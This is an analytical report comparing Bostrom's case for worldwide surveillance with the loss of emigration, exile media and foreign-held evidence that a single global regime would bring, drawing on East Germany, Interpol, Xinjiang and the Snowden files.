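# Loss of exit and outside checks under a single global surveillance regime

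## The two claims and the terms needed to compare them

A surveillance regime is the set of organisations, laws and technology by which an authority watches people and acts on what it sees. Every such regime so far has had a limit to its reach, usually a border. People beyond the border could shelter those it was hunting, publish what it was doing, sue it in their own courts, or run a more successful country nearby. A regime with worldwide coverage under one controlling authority (a "single global regime") would have nobody outside it to do these things. There is still a serious argument for watching the whole world. If small groups can get weapons of mass killing, some of them with help from AI, leaving any country unwatched might be fatal.

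The life of the economist Albert Hirschman illustrates how a border can protect a person. Heins (2020) recounts how Hirschman, who came from a Jewish family, escaped from Berlin in April 1933 at the age of 17. He moved through Spain, Italy and France, fought on the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War and then in the French army, and left through Marseilles for the United States in December 1940. The House Committee on Un-American Activities later harassed him there, but the German authorities could no longer reach him. If the authority in Berlin had also run the police in Spain, France and the United States, he could still have taken a train out of the city, but the same authority would have had his file at his destination and could have arrested him when he arrived.

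### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a country lets them down. Exit is leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a citizen emigrates. Voice is trying to change the firm, organisation or country through complaint, protest, publication or voting. The book deals only briefly with states. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) discusses them at length and reserves "exit" for people who physically move away, which excludes the secession of a province. In this report, exit likewise means physically leaving an authority's reach, mainly by emigration or asylum.

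One of Hirschman's examples of why a ruler might care if people leave comes from the Nambikuara of central Brazil, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described them in 1944. When a chief demanded too much or managed food badly, families left for a band with a better chief. Hirschman inferred that bands that lost members must have tried to improve, since otherwise they would have emptied out and the bands would have merged into one. He admitted that the anthropologists supplied little direct evidence for this. He also recognized that after a quarrel, those who stay may just be glad that the others left.

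Exit can even weaken voice, because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. Voice may grow where leaving is out of the question. Hirschman called the United States a "country of last resort" because most citizens found emigration almost unthinkable, and he credited some of its greatest achievements to the resulting urge to fix things at home. A later reply to him, *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that leaders should respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, and that the problem arises when leaving is possible but difficult.

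That probably doesn't hold for surveillance regimes. If it did, closing every border might do less harm than it seems. Hirschman's Americans could vote and publish, whereas a regime that watches closely enough can find its critics before they organise. For those critics, exit often makes voice possible. A single global regime would have no émigrés, who in Hirschman's terms keep fighting the old country from outside, unlike immigrants, who soon stop caring about it.

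### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known case for watching everybody is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Physicists did not know beforehand that bombs would be this difficult to build, and Bostrom attributes the difficulty to luck.

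The hypothesis itself is more exact than the picture. If technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has these features:

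- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems where states see their vital security at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

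Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". They matter because threats of punishment don't deter them. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion.

Persuading some would-be attackers not to attack would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a future weapon would take one attacker, a hundred, or many thousands, and Bostrom proposes treating each tenfold step as about equally likely. The chance that the world contains enough attackers then rises with the logarithm of their number. The base-10 logarithm of 8,000 is about 3.9 and that of 4,000 is about 3.6, so halving the group from 8,000 to 4,000 cuts the risk by about 8 per cent. Bostrom roughly estimates the reduction at 5 or 10 per cent.

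Bostrom argues that catching people while they prepare would work. He sketches how in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year and could cover the entire world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways someone could use it.

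Bostrom offers a "pro tanto" reason for the system in his vignette, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He gives no overall verdict on whether such a system would be worth having, though people often read the vignette as a proposal. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, warns readers not to infer from this that they are small, and concedes in passing that a world government would be a single point of failure. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* at one point treated the panopticon as Bostrom's plan. When a commenter objected, the critic conceded that the language had been sloppy and that the case was only pro tanto.

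In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) suggests a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He still takes the vulnerable version seriously, partly because a civilisation could be in danger for a long time without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the whole surface can burn, because magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. The inhabitants could learn very little about their risk from never having had a fire. The example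 shows that an unsuspected black ball is conceivable, but not that one is likely on Earth.

### The arguments as premises

The case against a single global regime can be called the no-outside argument:

1. People have corrected the abuses of national surveillance regimes partly from outside, by sheltering those who flee, publishing evidence, bringing lawsuits abroad, and competing as rival states.
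2. A single global regime would have no outside.
3. Checks from inside would not make up for the loss.
4. So the abuses of a single global regime would last longer than those of a national one, and might last for ever.

Statements of the argument tend to leave out premise 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If closing the exits made voice strong enough, as it did in Hirschman's America, a world regime might correct itself. The words "for ever" need still more support, because a regime without external checks (constraints from people or institutions it does not control) could still fall to a revolt, a split among its rulers or incompetence. Premise 1 is a historical claim that depends on how well each outside remedy has worked.

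The case for watching every country can be called the universal-coverage argument:

1. Some weapons, now or in future, let a few people cause a catastrophe.
2. Defence and deterrence will not reliably stop those people, so somebody has to detect and intercept them beforehand.
3. One uncovered country is enough for them to prepare in.
4. So surveillance must cover every country.

The Friendly World Hypothesis would be an objection to premise 1. For premise 2, Bostrom argues that the alternatives fail. Censorship doesn't work because other scientists rediscover the idea, controls on materials don't work if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are, and deterrence doesn't work against the apocalyptic residual. Premise 3 is his claim that not even one state may stay out, which he makes about a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

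The argument covers fewer dangers than the phrase "vulnerable world" suggests. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and close surveillance of individuals is central only to the kind in which it becomes easy for small groups to cause destruction. Another danger is that a government might gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could as easily increase that danger as reduce it.

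Somebody could accept every premise on both lists and so believe that the world needs surveillance everywhere, and also that surveillance everywhere under one authority might lead to permanent oppression. Whether these two beliefs contradict each other or only force an unpleasant choice depends on what "surveillance everywhere" includes.

### Coverage, control and scope

Three properties of a surveillance regime are often confused. Coverage is where it watches, control is who commands it, and scope is what it may watch for. Each can vary separately, so if coverage is either worldwide or partial, control single or divided, and scope broad or narrow, there are eight combinations. Most of the examples below adapt details from Bostrom's paper, several from its endnotes.

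| Coverage | Control | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Single | Broad | One world government runs the High-tech Panopticon in all countries |
| Worldwide | Single | Narrow | The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 that never took effect, puts nuclear energy under one international authority |
| Worldwide | Divided | Broad | Every state runs its own panopticon over its own citizens |
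| Worldwide | Divided | Narrow | Every state vets the staff of its dangerous-pathogen laboratories to an agreed standard |
| Partial | Single | Broad | One country has a panopticon and its interior ministry commands it |
| Partial | Single | Narrow | US federal agencies vet laboratory workers who have access to dangerous pathogens |
| Partial | Divided | Broad | One country has a panopticon, but the police see footage only if citizen reviewers pass it on |
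| Partial | Divided | Narrow | Several countries check laboratory staff under separate rules and others don't |

The citizen reviewers come from Bostrom, who suggests that the system send suspicious footage, with identities removed, to 100 random people and pass it to the authorities if at least ten vote for a closer look. The last row is close to the present state of laboratory security. Bostrom objects to its coverage, because bad actors can "shop around" for the laxest country.

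The universal-coverage argument supports only the first column. Its premises don't specify who gives the orders, and Bostrom describes multiple states monitoring their citizens. He says the hypothesis allows for either one dominant superpower or strong multilateral institutions, and he raises the possibility of a system that runs only with the permission of several independent parties. Getting from worldwide coverage to single control requires a further premise, that only a single authority could bring in the last unwilling state and keep it in. Bostrom does hold that reluctant states may need to be compelled, but the power to make a government monitor its laboratories is different from the power to command the people doing the monitoring. Anyone now proposing an international body for AI has to decide how much of each power to give it.

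The no-outside argument is mostly about the second column. A world of nearly two hundred national panopticons, each run by its own government, would be grim, and a dissident who fled from one country to another would have to wear a new tag on arrival. But the new government might not want to send him back, and it might be glad to publish what he knew. He would then have refuge, though not privacy. How long his refuge lasted would depend on whether the governments pooled their data and honoured each other's arrest requests. If they routinely did both, control would be divided only formally.

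Scope matters to both arguments. As Bostrom says, the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as releasing a plague. But the freedom tag records everything its wearer does, so its scope stays narrow only as long as whoever commands it keeps to a rule about what to look for. A single commander with no outside critics could change that rule quietly. An inspector who measures uranium at an enrichment plant has much less to misuse, because the instruments would not pick up a dissident's conversation whatever the orders were.

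## Leaving: what refuge abroad does and when it fails

Someone who escapes a national surveillance regime is usually safer. The state she leaves may also lose a nurse or an engineer it paid to train, and it may gain a critic its police can no longer arrest at home. These effects often occur separately, though people who defend the right to leave tend to treat them as one. East Germany let pensioners emigrate more readily than most people because it saw them as a burden. A dissident who leaves and then keeps quiet is safe but does little for the people who stayed.

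Hirschman knew this from his own case. According to Heins, he recalled that most young Jews, himself included, left Germany in the years after Hitler took power, and that their leaving greatly weakened the community that remained. He didn't think anyone could have protested effectively by then, whether they left or stayed, but he still suspected that a repressed sense of guilt was the true origin of his book. If protest was hopeless either way, the emigrants took little political power with them. They survived, so refuge can be worth having even when it changes nothing in the country people leave.

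Exile also changes what a critic can do. In *How Exile Shapes Online Opposition*, a study of Venezuelan activists, Esberg and Siegel (2022) point out that exile makes activists' networks more international and takes the activists out of daily life under the regime. An exile can probably get a meeting with a foreign minister more easily, but she no longer queues with the people she speaks for. A base abroad doesn't guarantee results either. Cuban exiles organised in the United States for six decades, with American government help, without bringing down the regime they had fled.

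### Foot voting

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who favors nearly open borders, objects to a world state in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) because nobody could leave it. He calls moving to live under a different government "foot voting" and thinks it has two advantages over voting in elections. A person who moves changes which government she lives under, while one vote among millions almost never changes the result of an election. She also has a reason to study her choice carefully because it has consequences for her, whereas most voters sensibly spend little time learning about policies they can't affect.

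For now, though, a foot voter needs another country's permission to enter. The United Nations estimated that there were about 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 per cent of humanity, so few people have ever voted with their feet by moving abroad. The figure doesn't measure how many people are trapped, because many of the other 96 per cent are happy where they are.

Somin concedes that a world government might give people more choice by removing the barriers that nation-states now put up against migrants, so that people could move freely to the region whose local policies suited them. He doubts that it would remove them, since many governments tolerate or enforce barriers to movement inside their own territory.

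The concession is larger than he makes it sound. For someone in a poor country with a corrupt provincial government, the right to settle anywhere on Earth would be a far better exit than she has today. But she could leave only the province, not the reach of the world authority. Free movement inside a single global regime could therefore make people much better off in most respects and still give them no refuge from its surveillance.

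Somin also calculates the risk that a democratic world government would become a dictatorship. He says a 1 per cent chance in any year comes to 37 per cent over a century, and a later version of the essay from the Cato Institute repeats the number. The correct figure is about 63 per cent, because 37 per cent is the chance of getting through the century without a dictatorship (0.99 to the power of 100). The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and a real risk would vary from year to year, but the corrected figure strengthens his case. People who see a national democracy in decline can at least try to leave the country before it fails.

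### Departures and protest in East Germany

For most of its history, East Germany seemed to support Hirschman's early view that exit tends to weaken voice, but the events of 1989 did not fit that view. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and tens of thousands of East Germans went west through it while growing crowds marched in Leipzig and other cities. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman concluded that flight and protest had brought the regime down together, whereas earlier cases had mostly shown them as alternatives.

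Hirschman's study is a detailed history based on documents and conversations with participants. Some marchers shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig told him that the reply could also mean "You won't get rid of us". That must have been unwelcome to the government, which had spent years getting rid of its critics. This kind of history can show how the two groups provoked each other, but not whether places that lost more people also had more protests.

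*Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (Pfaff and Kim, 2003) compared emigration and protest across East German counties in 1989. Counties with more emigration had more protest up to a point, beyond which more emigration went with less protest. Pfaff and Kim argue that when many people leave, those who remain see how widespread the discontent is, but they also lose friends and colleagues who might have marched with them.

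Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) builds on the first half of this. He argues that the mass departure gave protesters a focal point, an event so visible that people could guess, without any organisation, that others were also ready to act. He also suggests that protest against a regime with centralised power and coercive surveillance needs a trigger from outside the political system, such as exit. If he is right, a single global regime would be very hard to shake from within, because there would be no outside for a trigger to come from. But the claim that protest needs such a trigger is a strong one to rest mainly on one revolution.

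For many East Germans, leaving was a form of protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. Her evidence includes Amnesty International's annual reports on the country, which were written by foreigners and could not safely have been published by an East German at home.

### Rulers who choose their emigrants

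A government can also use emigration as what political scientists call a safety valve, letting its opponents leave so that they won't make trouble at home. Michael Miller and Margaret Peters, in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), examined half a century of migration between pairs of countries. Autocracies whose citizens were likely to leave mainly for economic reasons tended to last longer and to allow freer emigration. Those whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and autocrats restricted exit in response. Rulers therefore seem to fear emigration to some destinations much more than emigration in general.

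East Germany kept unusually good records of how it chose who could leave. Between 1949 and 1961, 2.7 million people left, about 15 per cent of its original population, and it built the Berlin Wall to stop the loss. After that it let out roughly 25,000 people a year. A secret 1977 directive allowed officials to approve emigration for people hostile to the regime when keeping them seemed more dangerous than letting them go. In a random sample of 540 application files from East Berlin in the 1980s, officials granted 29 per cent of first applications and were significantly more likely to approve applicants who had actively opposed the regime. They resisted letting economically valuable people go.

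The same opponents were also more likely to face surveillance or prison for having applied. If opposition had simply earned people permission to move to the West, East Germans who wanted to leave would have started opposing the regime. By punishing applicants first, officials deterred the mildly dissatisfied and learned who was determined. An exit visa system is therefore also a surveillance tool, because people who have hidden their views for years reveal them when they apply.

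In 1983 the East German regime had to let more people leave than it wanted. It was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany made easier travel and emigration a condition of two loans of a billion marks each. The Soviet Union also pressed the regime to accept new commitments on reuniting families, because it hoped for a disarmament agreement. First-time applications to emigrate rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, about 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate.

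Crime records allow a comparison between counties that lost many people in this wave and counties that lost few. In the year after the wave, attempts to cross the border illegally fell by about 15 per cent in the high-emigration counties, measured against the average before the wave, and other political crimes fell by nearly 13 per cent. From 1987 the fall in crossing attempts reversed. Over the whole period after the reform, illegal crossing attempts in those counties more than tripled relative to the others, and petitions about exit visas rose by about half. People had learned from neighbours who got out that leaving was possible and how to do it. Ordinary crime also fell, but that result disappears when measured per head, so it may only reflect a smaller population. The regime also chose who left, so differences in emigration between counties were not random, although the counties' trends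 had been similar before 1984.

The effect on the revolution five years later is less clear. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, which studies the same wave, finds that the wave reduced participation in the 1989 protests, and that increased demand for emigration offset only part of the reduction. This is hard to reconcile with Pfaff's claim that exit set off the protests.

The two findings concern very different departures. In 1984 officials approved the emigrants one at a time, and a Protestant bishop complained that they slipped away in secret. Groups that opposed the regime lost members and for a while could hardly function. In 1989 people decided for themselves to leave, and they went all at once in front of the world's television cameras. Exit may therefore weaken protest when the regime controls it and strengthen protest when the regime has lost control of it, at least until too many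 people have left. This interpretation rests on one country's experience, but it fits the numbers better than a general rule that exit weakens protest or that it strengthens it.

East Germans also had a better refuge than almost any other dissidents have had. West Germans spoke their language, and West Germany gave them citizenship automatically. A Uyghur or an Eritrean who gets over the border has no such country to go to.

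### Exit bans and pursuit abroad

About four in five of today's autocracies limit their citizens' travel abroad to at least some degree, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. A few, such as North Korea and Eritrea, stop nearly everyone from leaving. Most restrict only certain people, using exit visas, no-travel lists or control over passports. China confiscated the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011 and returned it four years later.

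Governments may pursue people who have left, a practice called transnational repression. Freedom House, an American organisation, counts its physical forms, including killings, abductions, assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. It had recorded 735 incidents for 2014 to 2021, and its total through 2024 was 1,219, committed by 48 governments in 103 countries. Part of the increase comes from older cases that researchers found later. The count excludes threats against relatives at home and government spyware on exiles' phones, and it can include only incidents that somebody reported. The total is tiny compared with 304 million migrants, but governments pick their targets from the few emigrants who speak out, and one abduction can frighten thousands of others into silence.

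Governments can also get other countries' police to do the work, through Interpol. The organisation links the police forces of 196 countries and arrests nobody itself. Its best-known tool is the red notice, a request to find a person and hold them until another country can seek extradition. Misuse tends to go like this:

1. A government charges a critic with something that sounds ordinary, such as fraud or membership of a terrorist group, and a compliant court signs a warrant.
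2. The government's national bureau sends the details to Interpol's headquarters in Lyon.
3. Staff there check the request against Interpol's constitution, which forbids it any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. They depend heavily on what the requesting government has told them, and a well-disguised case can pass.
4. Interpol circulates the notice. Each member country decides what legal force to give it, and some treat it as enough for an arrest.
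5. The exile may learn of it only when a border officer scans her passport.

A government can also send a "diffusion", a less formal alert that goes directly to the countries it selects.

The exile can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body that reviews the data Interpol holds. The commission must decide on a deletion request within nine months of accepting the case. If it finds that the data break Interpol's rules, Interpol must delete them. Interpol also has a policy against notices for recognised refugees when the request comes from the country they fled. But neither the commission nor Interpol can order a country to release a prisoner or delete the data from its own police database.

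Interpol can review and cancel a red notice, but the country holding the person still decides whether to release them. In November 2018 Thai police detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer whom Australia had accepted as a refugee, on a red notice requested by Bahrain. Interpol soon withdrew the notice, but Thailand held him for more than two months, until Bahrain dropped its extradition request after a campaign by Australia and other footballers. In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on a notice requested by China. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks, but Morocco kept him in custody until early 2025, when it let him leave for the United States.

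### Data requests under the UN cybercrime convention

A newer treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, could help governments obtain an exile's data while the exile remains abroad. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. States that join must give their authorities powers to preserve electronic data quickly, to compel service providers to hand it over and, for certain serious offences, to collect traffic data and intercept communications in real time. They must also help one another gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", whether or not it involves a computer. The convention defines a serious crime as one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

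Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups object mainly to this last duty. Each government decides which acts carry four years in prison, and some impose that sentence for insulting a ruler or for a same-sex relationship. Suppose an exile criticises her old government from an email account whose provider is in a third country. The government can label the criticism a serious crime and ask the third country for her messages and contacts. It can also ask the third country to keep the request confidential, so she may never find out.

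Defenders of the convention reply that the third country may refuse to help if the act is not a crime under its own law. It also has no obligation to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex. Another article rules out any reading of the convention that would permit the suppression of human rights. Defenders add that investigators need a faster way to get evidence of fraud, ransomware and child abuse from abroad, especially in countries that now have no arrangements for doing so.

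The government that receives a request decides whether to use these safeguards. A country with independent courts will probably refuse to hand over a dissident's emails, but two governments that both jail dissidents can trade such data without breaking the treaty if neither objects. Critics are right that the protection is weakest where exiles need it most. This won't be rare, because many exiles flee first to a neighbouring autocracy.

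More than 60 countries signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, and others can sign until the end of 2026. It takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it.

### What a single authority would add

One could argue that a single global regime would take away very little, because most people never emigrate, most autocracies already control who leaves, and the police of 196 countries already circulate one another's wanted lists.

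Nearly every rescue in this section depended on a second government. Hungary stopped guarding a border for its ally, West Germany used its money to get an exit rule changed, and Australia argued for the footballer al-Araibi, who was not yet its citizen. Even the safeguards in the cybercrime convention assume that one state makes a request and another can refuse it. Under a single authority, the office that wanted al-Araibi back would also have decided whether to hold him. A world regime could let regional courts refuse arrests, but if those courts could keep refusing, the regime would no longer have sole control. Exit already fails in serious ways, but the failures vary by country, so a person whom Thailand fails may still be safe in Australia. Under a single regime, that person would face the same failure everywhere.

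The loss would first affect the few people who can now get out. Whether their exit also protects those who stay is less clear. In *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, Martin compares exit to a network good, which is worth more to each owner when others have it too, as a telephone is. On this view, a government that could lose a large part of its population has a reason to treat everyone better. If only a few can leave, it can buy them off or let them go without doing much for the majority.

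This seems right about bargaining power, but even a single exile can help people at home. One person who gets out with evidence may be able to publish it or start a lawsuit. East Germany's rulers understood this fairly well and tried to choose who left and how quietly. A narrow exit protects those who stay mainly when the regime hasn't picked who leaves, the exiles can keep speaking, and someone at home can hear them.

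## Outside witnesses: foreign researchers, exile media and leaked files

An outside witness is anyone who can gather, keep and publish evidence about a surveillance regime where that regime cannot stop them. Some are exiles, who still need people beyond the regime's reach to check and publish the evidence they bring out. Others, such as the analysts in Toronto who examine phones for spyware, may never have visited the country they write about.

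To expose a regime, somebody has to obtain evidence, verify it, publish it and survive the retaliation. The evidence usually comes from an official inside the watched country who talks or copies a file, although satellites can collect some without anyone's help on the ground. Someone inside the country could in principle verify it, but they would have to call witnesses and compare records, which can be enough to get them arrested in a closed state. Where the government controls the press, publishers have to work abroad. Being abroad also protects them from retaliation, but it doesn't protect the official who talked or the publishers' relatives at home.

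### Police officers, tenders and satellite images

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In September 2017 Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US Congress, published an early account of mass detention there, *China Runs Region-wide Re-education Camps in Xinjiang for Uyghurs And Other Muslims*. Its sources were local police. An officer in Aktu County described three camps that held roughly 1,000, 600 and 300 people, and guessed that the total had reached 2,000. She listed five kinds of people the police sent there, including anyone who had thrown away a SIM card and anyone with relatives abroad. A second officer in the county put the number at several thousand but said only her superiors knew the exact figure. The two accounts are decent evidence that the camps existed but weak evidence of how many people they held.

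The reporters were safe in Washington, but police could still arrest their relatives. Gulchehra Hoja told Amnesty International (2018) that police had detained about 20 of her relatives early that year. They handcuffed her mother, who was in her seventies and had heart disease, and kept her in a crowded cell for nine days. Police had arrested Hoja's brother the previous September and told her mother it was because of Hoja's reporting. Six of the broadcaster's Uyghur staff in Washington had relatives in similar trouble. Hoja kept reporting because she thought nobody else could fill the gap.

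Fred Hiatt of *The Washington Post* probably overstated the role of Hoja and her 11 colleagues when he wrote that without them the world might not have known about the detentions. Human Rights Watch, an American organisation, called for the camps to close in the same month as the first report, and some of the best evidence was on Chinese government websites, though somebody had to know that it was worth looking for.

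In *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (2018), the German researcher Adrian Zenz looked for written proof of what Radio Free Asia and other press outlets had reported. In February 2018 a Chinese consul general had said of the camps that "we do not have such an idea in China". Zenz countered with the government's own recruitment notices and 73 of its procurement and construction bids, worth about 680 million yuan ($108 million). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published his findings. Other people could look up the same documents, so they didn't have to rely on the word of Zenz or an anonymous policewoman.

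Tenders can show that a county wanted a fenced compound, but they are a poor way to count prisoners. Zenz's estimate ranged from several hundred thousand people to just over a million, and he called all such numbers speculative. By August 2018 he thought the total might be nearer 1.1 million. Hoshur's *Tens of Thousands of Xinjiang’s Kuchar County Residents Held* reported that two advocacy groups put it at up to 3 million that same month, based on interviews. Their figure also included people who had to attend "education sessions" but did not necessarily live in a camp, which explains at least part of the difference.

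Journalists at BuzzFeed News (2020) then looked for the buildings, after noticing that Baidu Maps, a Chinese service, showed blank tiles over certain places. According to The Week's *China blanks out map to hide vast network of Uighur detention camps*, they first confirmed that the blanks appeared at camps whose locations were already public. But Xinjiang had five million blank tiles, many over military bases and other strategic sites. The journalists checked about 50,000 possible locations against images from Google Earth and other foreign suppliers. They found 428 sites that looked like prisons or detention centres, a total also given in The Map Room's *Blank Map Tiles Point to Locations of Xinjiang Detention Centres*. Of the compounds they identified, 268 were new.

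The censors' blank tiles helped the journalists only because uncensored pictures of the same places existed abroad. If one authority had controlled every satellite company, it could have blanked out those places on every map or, more effectively, replaced them with empty desert. The pictures could show walls and watchtowers but not who was inside or why, so BuzzFeed News also relied on former detainees.

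### The police app

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) partly explained how the police chose people, which the evidence above did not. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system that gathers data about everyone in Xinjiang and sends officers alerts through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it.

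The app could alert officers when someone used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad too long, or bought petrol for a car registered to somebody else. Having a relative with a new phone number was also grounds for investigation. The designers had marked 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious and counted avoiding one's own front door as a warning sign. The app also scored officers on how well they completed their tasks.

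China has justified the system as a defence against terrorism. The app did ask officers to look for violent videos and for the families of suicide bombers, but Human Rights Watch saw no clear link to terrorism in much of what the system flagged, and concluded that fighting terrorism was not a central goal. That conclusion is an inference about motive, and an official could reply that "micro-clues" are only meant to start an inquiry. Even so, the app is good evidence that a system with a narrow official purpose can have a very broad scope.

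A person under such a system has almost no way to learn its rules. One man told Human Rights Watch (2019) that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. When he told the police he had been released because he was innocent, they advised him to avoid public places. He knew the system had flagged him but not why, and engineers in Berlin could say more about the likely reasons than he could.

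Human Rights Watch checked that the app was genuine in two ways. Someone who already knew the app recognised the screenshots, and its digital certificate matched one in another app from the same developer. A state-owned military contractor owned that developer at the time. Neither company answered a letter. The investigators had no password and didn't connect to the police servers, so they could show what officers had orders to look for, but not how often an alert ended in detention.

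### The China Cables and the Xinjiang Police Files

A leaked police bulletin filled some of that gap six months later. It was one of the China Cables, classified papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put 706 in criminal detention. The leak also contained an operations manual signed by Xinjiang's top security official, who ordered staff to lock dormitory doors, leave no blind spots in the video surveillance, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year.

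Specialists checked the format, wording and signature of the leaked documents against known official papers. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", and its embassy in London said Xinjiang had only vocational training centres for preventing terrorism. A few weeks after publication, Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur in the Netherlands, said she had helped to pass the documents on and had received death threats. She went public partly because she thought publicity would make her safer, a protection she could hardly have expected in Xinjiang.

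The Xinjiang Police Files came out in May 2022. An anonymous hacker had taken them from police computers in two counties and given them to Zenz, who shared them with more than a dozen news organisations. They included thousands of photographs that police had taken of residents in 2018, more than 2,800 of whom were detainees, and instructions to shoot prisoners who kept running after a warning. Reporters checked the data embedded in the photographs, telephoned police officers named in the files, and found relatives abroad who recognised the faces. That last check depended on the diaspora, because relatives inside China could not safely have identified a face to a foreign reporter.

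China's foreign ministry called the files a smear by anti-China forces. Beijing has also attacked Zenz personally. His post at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington makes his politics fairly plain, so readers have reason to treat his interpretations with care. But a woman in Europe recognised her missing relative in one of the police photographs, which is evidence for the files that doesn't depend on his politics.

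China's story changed first. By October 2018 Beijing had stopped denying that the facilities existed. Its ambassador in Washington described them as "efforts to help people to learn skills", according to The Cambodia Daily, and Xinjiang rewrote its regulations to give them a legal basis. At the end of 2019 the region's governor announced that all the trainees had graduated. Reporters who visited later found that some camps had closed. But Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging more than half a million people between 2017 and 2021, and many Uyghurs went from a camp to a long prison sentence.

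Foreign governments probably did more than they would have without the evidence. The United States banned imports from Xinjiang unless the importer could show that they were made without forced labour. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China might have committed crimes against humanity. Five weeks later the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the findings.

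China released some detainees whose relatives had spoken out abroad but detained the relatives of other campaigners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One American Uyghur's vow*. New evidence has become harder to get. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Fading Ties* (2026) found that the state still prevents normal contact between Uyghurs and their families overseas, although Chinese officials say they are free to communicate. Foreign witnesses broke the secrecy around the camps and perhaps hastened the closure of some, but they did not end the repression.

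### Snowden and the copy in New York

Democracies hide surveillance too. In June 2013 the British newspaper *The Guardian* began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had copied and given to journalists in Hong Kong. The first was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records daily. Later documents described how GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, tapped undersea cables.

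British officials demanded the files Edward Snowden had leaked to *The Guardian* and threatened to go to court. British judges can forbid a newspaper to print state secrets, but American judges almost never can, because the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Guardian*'s editor, Alan Rusbridger, told the officials that copies existed in New York and Brazil and that his staff would continue reporting from New York. The government still wanted the London copy destroyed, so on 20 July 2013 *Guardian* staff used drills and angle grinders to destroy the computers in the basement while two GCHQ technicians watched.

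*The Guardian* continued its reporting and soon shared some of the material with *The New York Times*. The United States turned out to be the safest place to publish its own government's secrets. A foreign jurisdiction helped because its rules differed from Britain's and the paper could choose between them. With only one copy in one jurisdiction, the paper would have had to rely on persuading a judge.

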